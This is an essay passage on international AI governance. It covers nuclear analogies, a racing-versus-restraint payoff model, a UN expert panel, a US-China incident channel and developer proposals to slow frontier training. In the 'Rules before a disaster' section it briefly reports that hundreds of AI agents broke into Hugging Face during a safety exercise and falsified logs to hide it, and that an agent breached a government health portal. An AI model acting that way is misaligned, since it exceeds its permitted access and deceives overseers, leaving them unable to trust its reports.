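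The hardest objection to answer is that AI has so many uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear analogy puts too much weight on weapons and raises false hopes of stopping models from spreading. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer states peaceful nuclear energy in return for giving up the bomb because inspectors can usually tell a power station's fuel from bomb material. But the same AI model may help one user design a vaccine and another break into a hospital's computers.

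A rule could still cover only the largest training runs and leave ordinary uses alone. But a country that accepted a strict limit on training would give up some of the medical advances and economic growth that better models might bring, as well as military power, whereas a country that renounces nuclear weapons can keep its nuclear power stations. Limits on frontier AI therefore require a larger sacrifice, and governments will want stronger evidence of danger before they make it.

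### Rules before a disaster

The *Foreign Affairs* essay also says that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. There have been warnings. Nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale damage, according to the essay.

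The historical cases give only limited support to the idea that rules need a disaster first. Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement in 1946, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombing. The biologists at Asilomar and the states that banned blinding lasers both acted before a disaster, but neither group had to give up much. A disaster may matter more when restraint requires giving up more.

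Agreement between governments about the danger can also change the kind of problem they face. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 3 to each country and racing alone was worth 5. Suppose that any race, even by one country, has a probability p of causing a disaster that leaves both with −20. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − 25p on average, which is less than 3 once p is above 8%. Each country then prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so they face a coordination problem. If one country races anyway, the other still does better by racing too, because the probability of disaster is the same whether one country races or both do.

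If one government puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 2%, the first will therefore believe that both would keep a limit willingly, while the second will expect to profit from breaking it.

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth prefers to compare the AI race to Chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, though each would rather swerve than crash. The comparison fits AI only if one country can prevent the disaster by holding back alone. If a single racer could cause the disaster, a country that holds back loses its position and may suffer the disaster anyway.

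### Talks at the United Nations

The United Nations has started by addressing the disagreement over facts. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel reported to the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026.

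The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and they do not cover military uses. Governments use the dialogue to exchange views, and its chairs summarise the discussion. The Montreal Protocol's expert panels also only advise, but they advise parties that can tighten an existing limit at their next meeting. There is no such limit for the AI panel to advise on. Its work could still make a later agreement easier by bringing governments' estimates of the risk closer together, but only among governments that trust the panel.

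### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting was due by November and that it was unclear which incidents would trigger use of the channel. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

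The leaders met on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Back in Washington, Trump explained the need for "joint guardrails" by saying, "Problem is, it may be too super." KJZZ reported that the two governments had not said when they would negotiate them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding on military AI. There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session in November.

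Most details of the channel are still unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know of. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

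Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. They help rivals avoid misreading each other, but each side can carry on as before. If an American AI agent accidentally disables a Chinese power grid, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it was not an attack. The agreement doesn't oblige any company to train a smaller model or delay a release. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

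Such measures can still be valuable. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and their leaders used it during the 1967 Middle East war. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The first treaty limiting their long-range missiles followed in 1972, although growing equality between the two arsenals probably did more than the hotline to make it possible.

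A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Using the AI channel carries an additional risk, because an honest report of an accident may reveal to a rival what a secret model can do. Governments are most likely to use it when the other side has already noticed the damage and needs an explanation. They will be more tempted to keep quiet about a near miss inside a laboratory, even though that might be the more useful warning.

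### Developers ask for a slower pace

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter that asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, including ways to verify that others were slowing down too. In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

Amodei proposed legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A company that built a much stronger model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

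If a company now produces a new generation every six months, and can't do other useful work while it waits, this delay would lengthen the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. Evaluators would have more time, but it wouldn't help much if each generation brings larger surprises than the last. An American law also wouldn't slow developers in China.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small rivals, so they may welcome rules that keep newcomers out. The charge fits Amodei's proposal for outside testing better than his proposal for a waiting period. Testing could burden a newcomer that had just reached the frontier, but the waiting period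 would mostly delay the leading company and let the others catch up.

A rule can be good even when companies support it out of self-interest. Du Pont accepted limits on CFCs partly to stop foreign competitors from escaping them, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. For an AI rule, it is more useful to ask who would set the thresholds and whether a small company with a harmless model would have to meet them.

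Trump sees no reason to slow down. Kluth quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins," and adds that Beijing sees no way to ease off while it is slightly behind. In Shenzhen, according to VOA, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements", and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". A government with that view can accept a warning channel far more easily than a limit on training, because the channel doesn't slow it down.
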